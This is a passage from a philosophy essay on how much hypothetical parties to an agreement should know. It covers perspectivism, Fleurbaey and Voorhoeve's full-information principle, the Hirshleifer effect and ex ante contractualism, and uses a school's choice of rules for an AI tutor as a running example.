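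Fully informed parties sometimes choose caution, but only because the facts vary from case to case and the rule cannot vary with them. Whether they would choose it for the tutor depends on what the school doesn't know. If full solutions help some pupils and harm others, and the tutor cannot tell these pupils apart, informed parties would choose hints first as long as between 20% and 80% of pupils benefit from full solutions. But if full solutions affect all pupils in the same way, parties who knew the effect would never choose hints first, however many schools the rule covered.

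### Estimating what informed parties would agree to

A defender of the truth standard can reply that real people should use whatever evidence they have to try to work out what informed parties would agree to. There are at least three ways of doing this, and they give different answers.

The most obvious method is to act on the verdict that informed parties would most probably reach. Suppose the school has a credence of 0.6 that full solutions help. Informed parties would then have a 60% chance of agreeing on full solutions, so the school adopts them. The expected score is 6, compared with 8 for giving hints first. Similarly, if you have a credence of 0.6 that the miners are in shaft A, you block shaft A and save an expected 60 people instead of 90. This method can't lead to the cautious option at any credence, because informed parties wouldn't choose that option in any state.

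The school could instead average the informed parties' valuations. It would ask how much they would value each principle in each state, and weight the answers by its credence in that state:

Full solutions on request: (0.6 × 10) + (0.4 × 0) = 6

No full solutions: (0.6 × 0) + (0.4 × 10) = 4

Hints first: (0.6 × 8) + (0.4 × 8) = 8

A party whose beliefs were corrected to the evidence, with a credence of 0.6, would do the same calculation if it maximized expected value. For such parties, the evidence standard and this way of estimating the truth standard always give the same result. Kiesewetter (2011), in *“Ought” and the Perspective of the Agent*, follows Jackson in drawing a similar distinction about Jill. Maximizing expected value leads her to choose the mild drug, whereas doing whatever is most likely to turn out best does not. The AI system that Levine and colleagues describe compares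 expected benefits, which is closer to averaging than to relying on a single verdict.

Averaging works only if it comes before the agreement. If informed parties first agree on a principle in each state, one agreement will be for full solutions and the other for none, and combining these verdicts cannot show that hints first was a close second in both. The school also needs to know how strongly the parties prefer one principle to another. If hints first scored only 4 in each state, informed parties would still rank it second, but with the two states equally likely, its average would be the lowest of the three.

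The match with the evidence standard also fails for parties who do not maximize expected value. At a credence of 0.9, full solutions have an expected score of 9 and hints first still has 8, so maximizing expected value favours full solutions. A parent who wants to make the worst outcome as good as possible would choose hints first, because it never scores below 8. Informed parties face no risk, so their valuations do not reflect this parent's caution. Mason (2013), in *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness*, suggests that attending to the worst case may sometimes be more appropriate than maximizing expected value, for example when the risks fall disproportionately on one group. If full solutions would most harm pupils who are already struggling, the parent may have a good reason to be cautious.

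Some values cannot be averaged. Mason imagines someone who thinks that we must honour our parents and that nothing else matters. This person knows that one act would slightly dishonour them, and that each of two others would either honour them or dishonour them terribly. A moral view containing only the duty to honour our parents does not identify a second-best option, just as a recipe for sponge cake doesn't include instructions for baking without eggs. Similarly, a parent who thinks that handing over answers is simply dishonest may be unable to score the option of giving hints first. Kiesewetter (2018), in *What kind of perspectivism?*, points out that a Kantian could still favour Jill's mild drug without averaging, because we could not rationally want our own doctors to gamble with our lives.

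### Verdicts that hold in every state

A more careful school might act on a verdict only if informed parties would reach it in every state, because it could then be certain of what they would say. But this method would rule out the best option, which is hints first. No principle for the tutor is best in both states, so the method would not select one. Informed parties in both states would still agree that the school should not choose hints first, and the school would act on that verdict.

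Muñoz and Spencer found this problem in the mine case and call it the new Miners puzzle. If the miners are in shaft A, then, given all the facts, you ought to block shaft A. If they are in shaft B, you ought to block shaft B. Either way, you ought to block a shaft, so you know for certain that you ought to block one given all the facts, even though you should not block one.

The puzzle depends on inferring a general requirement from a specific one, as when we infer that someone who ought to go to Paris ought to go to France. Some philosophers reject this inference because of cases like Professor Procrastinate's. The professor ought to accept an invitation to review a book and then write the review, but would never write it, so perhaps ought not to accept. Muñoz and Spencer reply that the miners case is different, because someone who knew where the miners were would tell you which shaft to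 block, and in doing so would advise you to block one.

Some general verdicts should still count, however. In another of Muñoz and Spencer's cases, an avalanche has trapped 100 climbers in one of two caves, and the leader of a rescue team thinks each cave is equally likely. If the team goes to the wrong cave first, 50 climbers die. Another 10 die on the way down unless the team brings snowmobiles. The leader can't know which cave to choose but should certainly send the snowmobiles, because they save 10 people whichever cave the team visits first. Blocking a shaft has no such guaranteed benefit, because it saves everyone or no one depending on which shaft you block.

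Muñoz and Spencer therefore propose that you should do something if you know it improves the outcome whatever else you independently choose. For the school, this might support checking the tutor's worked answers for errors before deciding when pupils may see them. Even this rule has an exception, as when the leader's record shows that the team goes to the wrong cave 90% of the time with snowmobiles but only half the time without them. Taking the snowmobiles then saves an expected 55 climbers, and leaving the snowmobiles behind saves an expected 65.

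Muñoz and Spencer conclude that we should be guided by what we know about the value of the outcomes, and that knowing what we ought to do given all the facts has no separate authority. Applied to hypothetical agreement, this favours estimating how much informed parties would value each principle, rather than which one they would choose.

### Objectivism and perspectivism

Whether an informed verdict should have authority over an uninformed person depends partly on what we mean by "ought". Kiesewetter begins with a doctor whose patient will soon die without treatment. All the evidence indicates that treatment A will cure the patient and that treatment B will kill them. In fact, B is the cure and A is deadly. *Objectivists* such as G. E. Moore and Judith Jarvis Thomson hold that what people ought to do depends on all the facts, so the doctor ought to give B. *Perspectivists* hold that it depends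 on the person's beliefs or available evidence, and on either version the doctor ought to give A. Kiesewetter defends the evidence version, partly because the belief version would let people escape a requirement by refusing to believe an inconvenient truth.

The two views resemble the truth standard and the evidence standard, but they answer a different question. Someone could think the doctor ought to give B and still want the parties to an agreement to have only reachable evidence.

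The doctor's case does not settle the dispute, because an objectivist can say that the doctor was reasonable and blameless but wrong about what to do. Jill's case is harder for objectivists, because she isn't wrong about anything. If she ought to prescribe whichever drug is the cure, she knows that she ought not to prescribe the mild one. Kiesewetter argues that a rational person intends to do what they believe they ought to do. A rational objectivist in Jill's position would therefore have to reject the mild drug and take an even chance of killing someone to cure a skin complaint.

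Peter Graham, who defends objectivism, accepts that Jill should not gamble. According to the philosopher Claire Field, Graham argued in 2010 that a morally conscientious person in this position ought prudentially to take the safe option, even though morally they ought to take the best one and would be blameworthy for doing so. McHugh and Way, in *Objectivism and Perspectivism about the Epistemic Ought*, describe a related reply, that it can be rational to do what you know you ought not to do when that is the only way to avoid risking something much worse. They object that people don't reason like this. Jill would naturally think that she ought to prescribe the mild drug because the others are too dangerous, rather than that she ought not to prescribe it but will anyway.

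Philosophers also disagree about whether objectivism can guide anyone's actions. Fox (2019) argues in *Revisiting the Argument from Action Guidance* that if objectivism is true, no moral theory can ever correctly guide what people do. Way and Whiting (2017) argue in *Perspectivism and the Argument from Guidance* that appeals to guidance do not support perspectivism, and that objectivists can accept that "ought" guides action.

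Graham's main positive argument is that new information seems to show us what our obligations were all along. In an example that Mason quotes, you have promised Kenneth to turn on a light at six o'clock. All your evidence indicates that it is not six, but a friend who knows it is six says you are obliged to turn on the light. The friend seems to be right, although none of your evidence supports the claim. In *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness* (2021), Graham again defends objectivism, though tentatively, and distinguishes it from *ecumenism*, the view that both the facts and a person's beliefs or evidence determine whether an act is wrong.

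Mason replies that the example assumes what Graham needs to prove. She reads the friend's remark as shorthand for the claim that the friend's evidence supports turning on the light. If a knowledgeable colleague told Jill to prescribe a particular drug, Jill would ask what the evidence was rather than call the remark false or simply obey.

Mason defends *prospectivism*, the view that the right act is the best choice given the limits on what a person can know. In one example, a driver approaches a quiet junction in the middle of the night and could save other people a lot of money by getting home sooner to send an email. No car is coming, but the driver can't know this. On Mason's view, whether the driver may speed through depends on the risk of a fatal crash, and the empty road affects only how good the outcome would be.

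### Evidence that someone could have had

Mason admits that prospectivism also faces a version of Jill's problem, which comes from Holly Smith and depends on what a reasonable person would have believed. Suppose Jill can't work out which of the two dangerous drugs is the cure, but knows that a more reasonable doctor could. She then knows that the mild drug is not the best choice by a reasonable doctor's standard, yet it would be reckless for her to prescribe anything else. Mason concludes that people who are less than reasonable need a further sense of "ought" that takes account of their limitations.

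The evidence standard has this problem too. Suppose a list in the mine's office shows which shaft the miners went into this morning. You could easily have read it, but you didn't, and now there is no time to fetch it. If your party has all the evidence you could reasonably have obtained, it knows where the miners are and rejects blocking neither shaft, just as a party corrected to the truth would. The evidence standard supports the cautious choice only if it is limited to evidence you can still reach before you have to act.

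The same question of timing arises when someone else has the evidence. Suppose a colleague knows which drug is the cure and can tell Jill. The colleague should obviously say that she ought to prescribe that drug. But perspectivism seems to imply that this is false, because Jill's evidence when she hears the advice still favours the mild drug.

Michael Zimmerman, another perspectivist, first replied that such advice can be morally justified even though it is untrue. Kiesewetter recounts that Zimmerman later argued instead that when Jill asks what she ought to do, she is asking what she would be obliged to do later if she and her colleague both did everything they ought to do in the meantime. Since the colleague ought to share the information, the answer is to prescribe the cure.

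Kiesewetter objects with a case in which the colleague refuses to help. If both of them had done what they ought to do, Jill would know which drug is the cure. On Zimmerman's reading, she can therefore work out that the mild drug is the wrong answer to her question. But a conscientious doctor who had been refused help would prescribe that drug. Kiesewetter suggests asking instead what Jill would be obliged to do if she alone did everything she ought to.

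Kiesewetter's own solution, in the 2011 paper, is that what someone ought to do at a given time depends on the evidence available to them then. The colleague speaks truly, because Jill will have heard the advice by the time she acts. If the colleague is out of earshot, or Jill has good reason to distrust the colleague, she ought to prescribe the mild drug, and Kiesewetter thinks the colleague should agree on reflection. The view also gives a sensible answer about the list in the mine's office. You ought to have read it this morning, but now that you have no time to fetch it, you ought to block neither shaft.

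Nobody can ask a fully informed party to a hypothetical agreement whether full solutions help, so on Kiesewetter's view the party's knowledge does not change what the school ought to do. A developer with results from hundreds of other schools, however, can share them. If it does so before the school decides, the school's evidence may justify a bolder principle than giving hints first. Otherwise, the school should remain cautious.

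### What people owe to those they harm

Perspectivism is harder to defend when a person's reasonable choice harms someone else. In a case of Thomson's that Kiesewetter discusses, Billy comes home and switches on his hallway light, as he does every evening. Through coincidences nobody could have predicted, the switch causes a small flash of lightning in the house next door, which badly burns his neighbour Alice. Thomson held that Billy was obliged not to touch the switch. Perspectivists think he did nothing wrong, but it is natural to say that Alice had a right not to be burned by him.

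Bruno (2025), in *Perspectivism and Rights*, argues that perspectivism seems incompatible with rights that everyone holds against everyone else. To avoid denying that such rights exist, he proposes that the corresponding obligations are only prima facie normative. A person could then have an obligation to someone else that does not settle what he ought to do. Bruno returns to the dispute in *Risk, Recklessness, and Objectivism* (2026).

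The parties to an agreement might therefore need different information for different principles. To decide whether people may use their light switches, the parties need to know only how rarely this harms anyone. But a principle about who should pay for Alice's treatment has to refer to what actually caused her burns, even if Billy could not have known the cause when he came home.

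## Facts about the future that no one can yet know

Nobody could have foreseen that Billy's light switch would burn Alice, but a party who knew every truth about that evening would have known it. A party representing Alice would then reject any rule that let Billy touch the switch. Most rules leave somebody worse off than another rule would, and a party who knows that it represents that person has a reason to insist on a different rule. A theorist therefore has to decide whether parties may know how things will turn out, especially who will gain and who will lose.

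### Fixed, open and conditional facts

Some facts about the future are already fixed, though nobody has discovered them. A child may carry a gene that will stop a certain vaccine from working. A party whose beliefs were corrected to the truth would know about the gene, just as Fred's party knows which box holds the diamond.

If a lottery machine is truly random, there is probably no fact yet about which ball it will release on Saturday. A defender of the truth standard can say that the parties know only the odds. Railton said the same of someone who knew all the physics of a uranium sample.

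What happens may also depend on which principle the parties adopt. For example, how good a pupil is at algebra at sixteen could depend on what the school tells its tutor to do this year. The party therefore needs to know how good the pupil would be under each principle, not just how good the pupil will be.

*The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) further distinguishes foreknowledge from discovery. Foreknowledge concerns facts that everyone will learn in time, such as tomorrow's weather, so the only advantage anyone can have is to know them early. Discovery concerns facts that stay hidden until somebody investigates, such as the melting point of a new alloy. Next summer's exam results will become known anyway, but the effect of full solutions on learning has to be discovered. A school could use its tutor for ten years without finding out whether full solutions had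 helped.

### Two children and two medicines

In *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012) imagine two ten-year-olds, Adam and Bill, who will go blind unless a stranger, Teresa, helps them. Teresa can make only one of two medicines, and must give it to both children. The first would leave both with a considerable visual impairment, able to read a newspaper with difficulty but not to recognise a friend across the street. The second would leave one child with excellent sight and the other with a severe impairment, able to make out basic shapes only at a short distance. Each child is equally likely to be the one with excellent sight.

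Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve gave excellent sight a value of 1, the considerable impairment 0.8 and the severe impairment 0.65. These values already account for risk, because they reflect the gambles that a rational guardian would accept for a child's sake.

| Medicine | If Adam is the lucky one | If Bill is the lucky one | Each child's expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Adam 0.8, Bill 0.8 | Adam 0.8, Bill 0.8 | 0.8 |
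| Risky | Adam 1, Bill 0.65 | Adam 0.65, Bill 1 | 0.825 |

Economists call a judgement *ex ante* if it rests on people's prospects before the outcome is known, and *ex post* if it rests on the outcomes themselves. Under the *ex ante Pareto principle*, we should choose an option if it gives every person a higher expected value than any other option does. The risky medicine meets this condition. If each child had a guardian who knew only what Teresa knows, both guardians would agree to it for the same reason, so their agreement would not depend on conflicting beliefs.

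Suppose, though, that Teresa is an egalitarian, who cares about how well off people are and about reducing inequality between them. If she knew that Adam would be the lucky one, she would choose the safe medicine, because improving Bill's sight from 0.65 to 0.8 matters more to her than improving Adam's from 0.8 to 1. If she knew that Bill would be the lucky one, she would choose it for Adam's sake. So although she doesn't know which child would be lucky, she knows that she would choose the safe medicine if she found out.

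Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think this settles the matter. Their *principle of full information* holds that if you know you would rightly rank two options the same way in every possible state of the world, you should rank them that way now. Teresa should therefore give the safe medicine, even though both children have better prospects with the risky one.

The guardians' consent seems to count against this. But suppose Teresa knew that Adam would be the lucky one and Bill's guardian did not. The guardian would still accept the risky medicine, but Teresa could not use that consent to justify her choice to Bill. Nor could she justify it if she could easily have found out who would be lucky but hadn't bothered. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve conclude that she should care about what fully informed guardians would tell her, one of whom would always object to the risky medicine.

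Marc Fleurbaey made a similar argument earlier, in *Assessing risky social situations* (2009). He imagined an omniscient being who shares your values. If this being told you which option to choose, you should obviously follow its advice. When one option is better in every state of the world, you can work out that advice without hearing it. In these limited cases, this answers Sayre-McCord's complaint that we cannot consult an ideal observer.

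The argument does not show that fully informed guardians would agree, because the lucky child's guardian would want the risky medicine and the unlucky child's guardian would want the safe one. Teresa's concern for the worse-off child settles the disagreement. If she cared only about the total, she would prefer the risky medicine in both states, because 1.65 is more than 1.6, and full information would give her no reason to depart from what the uninformed guardians want. A theorist who corrects the parties' beliefs but not their values therefore can't assume that they will choose the safe medicine, because they will do so only if they already care enough about whoever ends up worst off.

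### Where full information gives no verdict

If Adam were the only child, the principle would give Teresa no guidance. She would prefer the risky medicine if she knew that it would give him excellent sight, and the safe one if she knew that it would not. She cannot ensure that she chooses as she would with full information, and Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve do not object to her choosing whichever medicine gives Adam better prospects. The same is true for two children who will either both be lucky or both be unlucky. The principle also gives no guidance in the Miners case, because blocking a particular shaft is better than blocking neither only if the miners are in it.

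For the tutor, the principle matters if full solutions affect pupils differently. Suppose full solutions are worth 10 to half the pupils and 6.5 to the other half, giving hints first is worth 8 to everyone, and nobody can tell the two groups apart. Full solutions then have an expected value of 8.25 for every pupil. But an egalitarian school knows that half its pupils would do worse with full solutions, so it should choose hints first. If full solutions were instead equally likely to be worth 10 to every pupil or 6.5 to every pupil, the school would have no such reason to reject the higher expected value.

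Fleurbaey looked for a single method that would give both of these results. For each state of the world, the method finds the level of well-being that would be just as good as the actual distribution if everyone had it. It then averages those levels across the states. To illustrate this with the two children, suppose that we use the harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays closer to the lower number:

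Risky medicine, one child lucky: 2 ÷ (1/1 + 1/0.65) ≈ 0.788 in either state

Risky medicine, both lucky or both unlucky: (0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 0.65) = 0.825

The safe medicine is worth 0.8, which is more than the risky one when the children's outcomes differ, but less when their outcomes are the same. The method penalizes inequality without making people more cautious about their own lives than they want to be.

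Fleurbaey also considered what happens if we look only at whether people's prospects are equal. Suppose climate change will either benefit the far north and south and harm the tropics, or do the reverse, and that well-being will be distributed much worse than today in either case. If nobody knows which will happen, everyone's expected well-being might be no lower than before. A method that compares only prospects would then treat the change as harmless, although everyone knows they will judge it a catastrophe once it has happened.

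Fleurbaey seems to have changed his mind about one extension of the principle, which says to choose an option that is better than another in some states and equally good in the rest. In the earlier paper, he found this much less compelling than the main principle, because the state that comes about may be one in which the two options are equally good. Later, with Voorhoeve, he found it obvious that you should choose the option that might be better and cannot be worse. The later view seems right if choosing that option requires giving up nothing else.

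Even when the principle applies, we have to describe the outcomes carefully. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve give the example of someone deciding whether to go for a run or watch the Oxford–Cambridge boat race, which is exciting because the viewer doesn't know who will win. To find out which choice is better given full information, we should compare the run with watching in ignorance while Oxford wins, and with watching in ignorance while Cambridge wins, rather than with watching when the result is already known. An informed party can similarly take into account that the person it represents will be living in ignorance, and may enjoy the suspense or suffer from the worry.

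### Whether a fair chance counts for something

Teresa could be criticised for ignoring that the risky medicine treats the children fairly by giving them equal chances. A third medicine that was certain to give Adam excellent sight and leave Bill severely impaired would produce the same pattern of outcomes, but many people think the risky medicine is fairer because it gives Bill a chance of excellent sight.

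Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve consider two explanations. On the *prophylactic view*, a lottery is fair because it prevents favouritism. Everyone knows that Teresa has no favourites, so she needs no lottery and should still choose the safe medicine. On the *distributive view*, a chance is itself something of value to share out. Bill's chance does nothing for his eyesight once he has lost, but he did have one.

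If the distributive view is correct, our description of the outcomes has to include the chances. Teresa should then compare a world in which both children have 0.8 and never had a chance of more with a world in which one has 1, the other has 0.65, and the worse-off child had a fair chance of being the better-off one. This comparison is the same whichever child is lucky, so the principle of full information still applies, but it no longer determines which medicine she should choose. If we use the harmonic mean to value the outcomes, the safe medicine is ahead by only about 0.012, so Teresa wouldn't have to value fair chances very highly to change her mind.

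This reply weakens the case against the risky medicine but does not restore the ex ante Pareto principle. That principle would favour the medicine because it is in each child's expected interest, whereas the distributive view favours the medicine, if at all, because it makes an unequal result less unfair.

### Adults, agents and mammograms

Adam and Bill are children, so neither has asked for anything. Suppose instead that they were adults who knew as much as Teresa and both asked for the risky medicine. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve doubt that respect for their autonomy would require her to provide it, though it would seem to. They question whether deferring to someone's imperfectly informed preference promotes that person's autonomy at all. They also argue that autonomy covers only choices a person has a right to make, and the medicines belong to Teresa.

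The doubt about imperfect information seems to go too far. Hardly anyone makes a fully informed choice, and we normally think respecting people includes letting them take risks. The argument about ownership is better, but it doesn't help much with hypothetical agreement, where the point is to find rules people could accept as their own. A school does not own its pupils' education the way Teresa owns her medicines.

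Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve also concede that Teresa may well have good reason to provide what Adam and Bill both want if each has appointed her to act in his expected interest. They apply this to the US Preventive Services Task Force's 2009 decision on whether to recommend breast cancer screening every two years for all women in their forties. The Task Force judged that the expected costs of screening, including the harms of initial and follow-up tests, slightly outweighed the expected benefits for each woman, so it recommended against routine screening. But screening would have prevented some early deaths, and so improved the lives of women who would otherwise have been among the worst off.

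Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve accept that doctors, as their patients' agents, should not advise a woman to have a test that is against her expected interest. But Task Force members are also public officials with a duty to distribute health fairly. They could consider moving money from services that benefit every woman a little to better equipment that produces fewer false alarms. Screening might then no longer be a net burden, and doctors could recommend it in good conscience. Losing the other services might slightly lower every woman's overall prospects, but Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think the change could be justified because fewer women would die young.

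A tutor hired by one family is much like a doctor with a patient. A school that chooses a rule for all its pupils is more like the Task Force, and has to answer to the pupils who do badly under the rule as well as those who do well.

### Foreknowledge and insurance

Knowing who will lose is not always an improvement, because it can destroy agreements that would have been good for everyone. Suppose that two traders have 100 each, and that one of them is about to lose 80 in a flood. Each is equally likely to be the victim. The usefulness of money to each trader is the square root of the amount, so that losing money hurts more the less one has. They could each keep their own money or agree to share whatever is left, which would give them 60 each:

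Keep your own money: (0.5 × √100) + (0.5 × √20) ≈ 7.24

Share what is left: √60 ≈ 7.75

While neither trader knows whom the flood will hit, both should agree to share, because sharing insures each of them against the loss. But if they learn before agreeing that the flood will hit the second trader, the first will refuse, because keeping 100 is worth 10 to the first trader and the second, who now expects only 20, has nothing to offer in return.

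This is now called the *Hirshleifer effect*. Hirshleifer showed that people who dislike risk may prefer that information about the future not become public before they trade, and would even pay someone who knew the answer to keep quiet. The uninsured gamble is worth the same to each trader as a guaranteed 52.4, and sharing gives each 60. Each would therefore pay up to about 7.6 to prevent an early announcement.

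Hirshleifer added that the conclusion changes if people can use the information to produce more. Suppose that a warning would let the unlucky trader move some goods out of the cellar and save 20 of the 80. The warning would then be worth having even if it prevented the agreement, but it would be better still to agree first and hear the warning afterwards:

Hear the warning and don't share: (0.5 × √100) + (0.5 × √40) ≈ 8.16

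Agree to share, then hear the warning: √70 ≈ 8.37

*The Two Faces of Information*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, studies this trade-off in a model of a whole economy. Public information helps people protect themselves against shocks but makes it harder for them to share risks with others. Under some conditions in the model, information is harmful overall, even if it is free and precise.

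Insurance is a serious problem for the truth standard. Two fully informed traders would never agree to share a loss, even though both would want such an agreement before knowing who would need it. If hypothetical agreement is to justify insurance, or any public service that mainly helps the unlucky, the parties can't be fully informed.

### What the veil hides

Rawls's veil of ignorance provides the right kind of ignorance because it hides the parties' own positions but not general facts. The parties representing the traders would know that a flood will ruin one trader but not which one, so they would agree to share the loss. They would agree even if the flood had already happened, because the veil hides even facts that real people know. This is useful because real governments have to justify flood relief to taxpayers who know that their own houses are dry.

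The veil therefore departs from the evidence standard as well as the truth standard. A rich person has excellent evidence of being rich, but Rawls kept this knowledge from his parties because they might use it to bargain for rules that favour the rich. Correcting mistakes and preventing bias are different aims, and a theorist can pursue both by giving parties the best available view of general facts while hiding their own place in the world. For example, the parties might know that full solutions harm pupils who have nobody at home to help them, but not whether they represent such a pupil.

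A rule made behind the veil can still refer to particular facts. The parties could agree that the tutor should give more hints to pupils who have no help at home, without knowing which pupils these are. The tutor or a teacher would find that out later. Similarly, the traders do best if they agree to share before they hear the warning.

How much the veil protects the worst off depends on how the parties deal with their ignorance. The economist John Harsanyi imagined someone with an equal chance of being anyone in society, and argued that this person would choose whatever produces the greatest total expected welfare. With the traders' money, this leads to sharing. But if Teresa knew that Adam would have excellent sight and Bill a severe impairment, Harsanyi's test would still favour that medicine, because an equal chance of being either child is worth 0.825. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve reject the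 test because they think it treats a loss to one person and a gain to another as if both happened to the same person. Brian Barry asked more generally why moral judgements should be those of someone pursuing their own interests in ignorance. Rawls did not let his parties assume equal odds of being anyone, so they would not reason as the person Harsanyi imagined does.

### Complaints before and after the event

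Followers of Scanlon ask whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle, and they face a version of the same choice without a veil. On Scanlon's view, each person can object only to how a principle affects them individually, so many small complaints cannot add up to outweigh a serious one. In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen (2019) explains that contractualists disagree about when people make these complaints. *Ex ante contractualists* consider each person's prospects before anyone adopts the principle, and discount a possible harm by how unlikely it is. *Ex post contractualists* consider how the principle actually affects people, and do not discount the complaint of anyone who suffers the harm. Scanlon first held the ex post view and later moved to the ex ante one.

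Johann Frick's example of mass vaccination shows why judging by prospects is attractive. A virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine will save them all but leave each with a paralysed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of complete recovery and a 0.1% chance of death. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, supposes that full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8, and death 0. The first vaccine then has an expected value of 8 for each child and the second 9.99. A parent with one child would choose the second, and Frick argues that we should do for a million children what we would do for each of them. Ex post contractualists seem committed to the first vaccine, because about a thousand children will die from the second, and each has a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg.

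Other examples count against the ex ante view. In a case by Sophia Reibetanz Moreau that Suikkanen describes, a hundred labourers are about to work in a field containing one unexploded mine, which is certain to injure one of them seriously. You can remove the mine, but will catch pneumonia if you do. The injury is ten times as bad as the pneumonia, but each labourer has only a 1% chance of suffering it. On the ex ante view, each labourer's complaint is therefore a tenth as strong as yours, and you may leave the mine there. Reibetanz Moreau objects that we know someone will be injured, and that not knowing the person's name is no reason to discount their complaint. Scanlon's original objection was that a rule forcing a few randomly chosen people to undergo painful medical experiments might be in everyone's interest before anyone is chosen.

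Rüger makes the point about names with a case in which a villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes. You must let him either shoot Zeta, who will die, or shoot at the other 25, whose stronger boxes will save their lives but leave them disfigured, with a well-being of 9.5 instead of 10. Contractualists should protect Zeta. In a second version, the boxes are opaque and anyone could be in the weak one. Each hostage's expected well-being is then about 9.62 if the villain shoots at the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. Frick's view would now permit you to let the villain kill whoever is in the weak box. It is hard to believe that making the boxes opaque could change whether this is permissible.

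In *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, Steuwer (2021) proposes a compromise based on whether the victim's fate is already fixed. In one case he takes from Michael Otsuka, a government can stop a deadly pathogen only by causing Bob Johnson in Florida to lose a leg or by releasing a cloud of dust over California's forty million people. The dust is certain to kill exactly one Californian, who has a rare genetic predisposition. Nobody knows who this person is, but they already exist. Steuwer gives them a full-strength complaint, which outweighs Bob's.

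In the next case, a giant roulette wheel will randomly select one Californian to die. Until it spins, the government's choice is not certain to kill any particular person. Each Californian has only a one in forty million chance of dying, and Steuwer thinks the government may take this risk to save Bob's leg. Otsuka disagrees, because someone will certainly die in both cases.

A defender of the truth standard could find Steuwer's proposal attractive because the parties would know everything that is already settled, such as who has a particular gene, and only the odds of what is still open. But the proposal makes a lot depend on facts that are hard to establish. Frick's risky vaccine might fail because of something random in each child's body, or because of a gene that a thousand of the children already have. On Steuwer's view, it seems we could use the vaccine in the first case but not in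 the second, even if doctors could never tell which case they were in and just as many children would die.

Steuwer suggests that ex post contractualists should consider the complaint of whoever turns out worst off, discounted by the chance that nobody is harmed. If each Californian independently has a one in forty million chance of being shot, for example, there is a 63% chance that at least one will die, so the complaint is discounted by 37%. A simpler rule would count a complaint at full strength whenever someone is certain to be harmed, but Steuwer points out that this would make tiny possibilities too important. Suppose that a coin toss will harm one of two people and benefit the other. If the coin might land on its edge and harm nobody, harm is no longer certain, and the complaint would no longer count at full strength.

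The ex ante view has a deeper difficulty, because a person's prospects can depend on how we describe that person. *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* gives the example of a doctor, Penelope, who has one dose of medicine for two patients, Alice and Belinda. A full dose is worth 10 to either patient, half a dose 4, and no dose 0. Penelope could split the dose or give all of it to whoever arrives first. The receptionist says that Ms Smith has arrived and Ms Jones is delayed. Penelope knows that these are her two patients, but not which of them is Alice. Giving the whole dose to the first arrival has an expected value of 5 for Alice and 5 for Belinda, so it is better for each of them than splitting it, which gives each 4. But it gives Ms Smith 10 and Ms Jones 0, so it is clearly worse for Ms Jones than splitting it.

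The paper proposes that an option gives everyone better prospects only if it does so under every way of naming them. On this reading, Teresa's risky medicine does not give both children better prospects, because it is worse for "the child who will be unlucky". The ex ante Pareto principle then no longer conflicts with her choice of the safe medicine, but it also gives much less guidance in other cases.

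Suikkanen looks for a middle way in which people object to what a principle has done to them, including the risks they had to live with as well as the harms they suffered. This might explain why a child with a paralysed leg and a child who was exposed to a risk of death both have a complaint. The view still requires a way of comparing the two complaints.

A risk can be acceptable in advance and still leave someone with a claim afterwards, as in the case of Alice's burn. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that ex ante contractualism cannot explain why victims of useful but risky practices should receive reasonable compensation. The example of the traders suggests a partial answer, since people who all face the same risk have good reason to agree beforehand to compensate whoever is unlucky. But people who benefit from a practice and are never in danger from it don't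 have this reason to agree.

### When people's future wishes are still open

People's own wishes may also change in ways nobody can predict. Yudkowsky used *spread* to mean unpredictability in what an extrapolated person would want. For example, you might have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow because your wish depends on something random, something fixed but unknown, or a calculation too difficult to carry out. Yudkowsky distinguished spread from *muddle*, where a person's wishes conflict, as when someone would not want a banana if they had one but would complain if they didn't.

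Uncertainty about what kind of person you want to become can matter much more than uncertainty about whether you will want a banana, because the answer may affect hundreds of later decisions. Yudkowsky thought that some of humanity's possible futures similarly depend on choices that people have not yet made. Where these choices are unpredictable, he wanted coherent extrapolated volition to "leave options open, waiting for our decision". If people's wishes were too unpredictable, an AI system in the early stages of carrying out the proposal should not guess, but leave the problem unresolved and call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down in a controlled way.

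His suggestion that a distant wish should count more against an action than for one also applies to wishes we can't predict. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant descendants will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. This would be a poor reason to fill everyone's life with cheesecake now, but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying all the cheesecakes, because we would lose very little by keeping some if the descendants turned out not to care.

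Yudkowsky wanted to leave options open partly because he believed that at least some of the key decisions about the future rightly belong to the people alive today and to later generations, who should be free to rethink them. This reason still applies to a party who already knows what people will decide, even though such a party would seem not to need open options as a precaution, just as parties who know where the miners are don't need to be cautious. For example, someone can know which career a friend will eventually choose and still think it wrong to enrol the friend in a course for it now.

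Leaving options open is harder when the choice of principle helps to determine what people will want. Yudkowsky saw this problem in his own proposal. An AI system that acts on people's future wishes would be one of the main influences on that future, so the wishes it predicts would depend on what it does. He was still working out how to order the steps so that the calculation would not loop forever.

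The same thing could happen on a small scale with the tutor. Suppose that a pupil who gets full solutions on request will lose interest in mathematics, take up the trumpet, and at sixteen be glad of the free evenings. If the tutor gives only hints, the same pupil will come to love mathematics and be glad of the struggle. A party who knew both futures would see that the pupil would approve of whichever rule they had grown up with, so the party could not use the pupil's future wishes to choose between the rules. The school could still prefer a rule that leaves the pupil able to change direction later, but it would have to weigh that benefit against the free evenings.

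## Which principles can be settled while the science is not

A school can agree on some principles before it knows how its pupils will turn out. Pupils, parents and teachers disagree about whether full solutions help, but they all think the tutor should help pupils learn, and no study of full solutions would change their minds about that. Some principles seem to depend on unsettled facts much more than others, and the philosopher G. A. Cohen offered a general explanation.

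### Cohen on facts and principles

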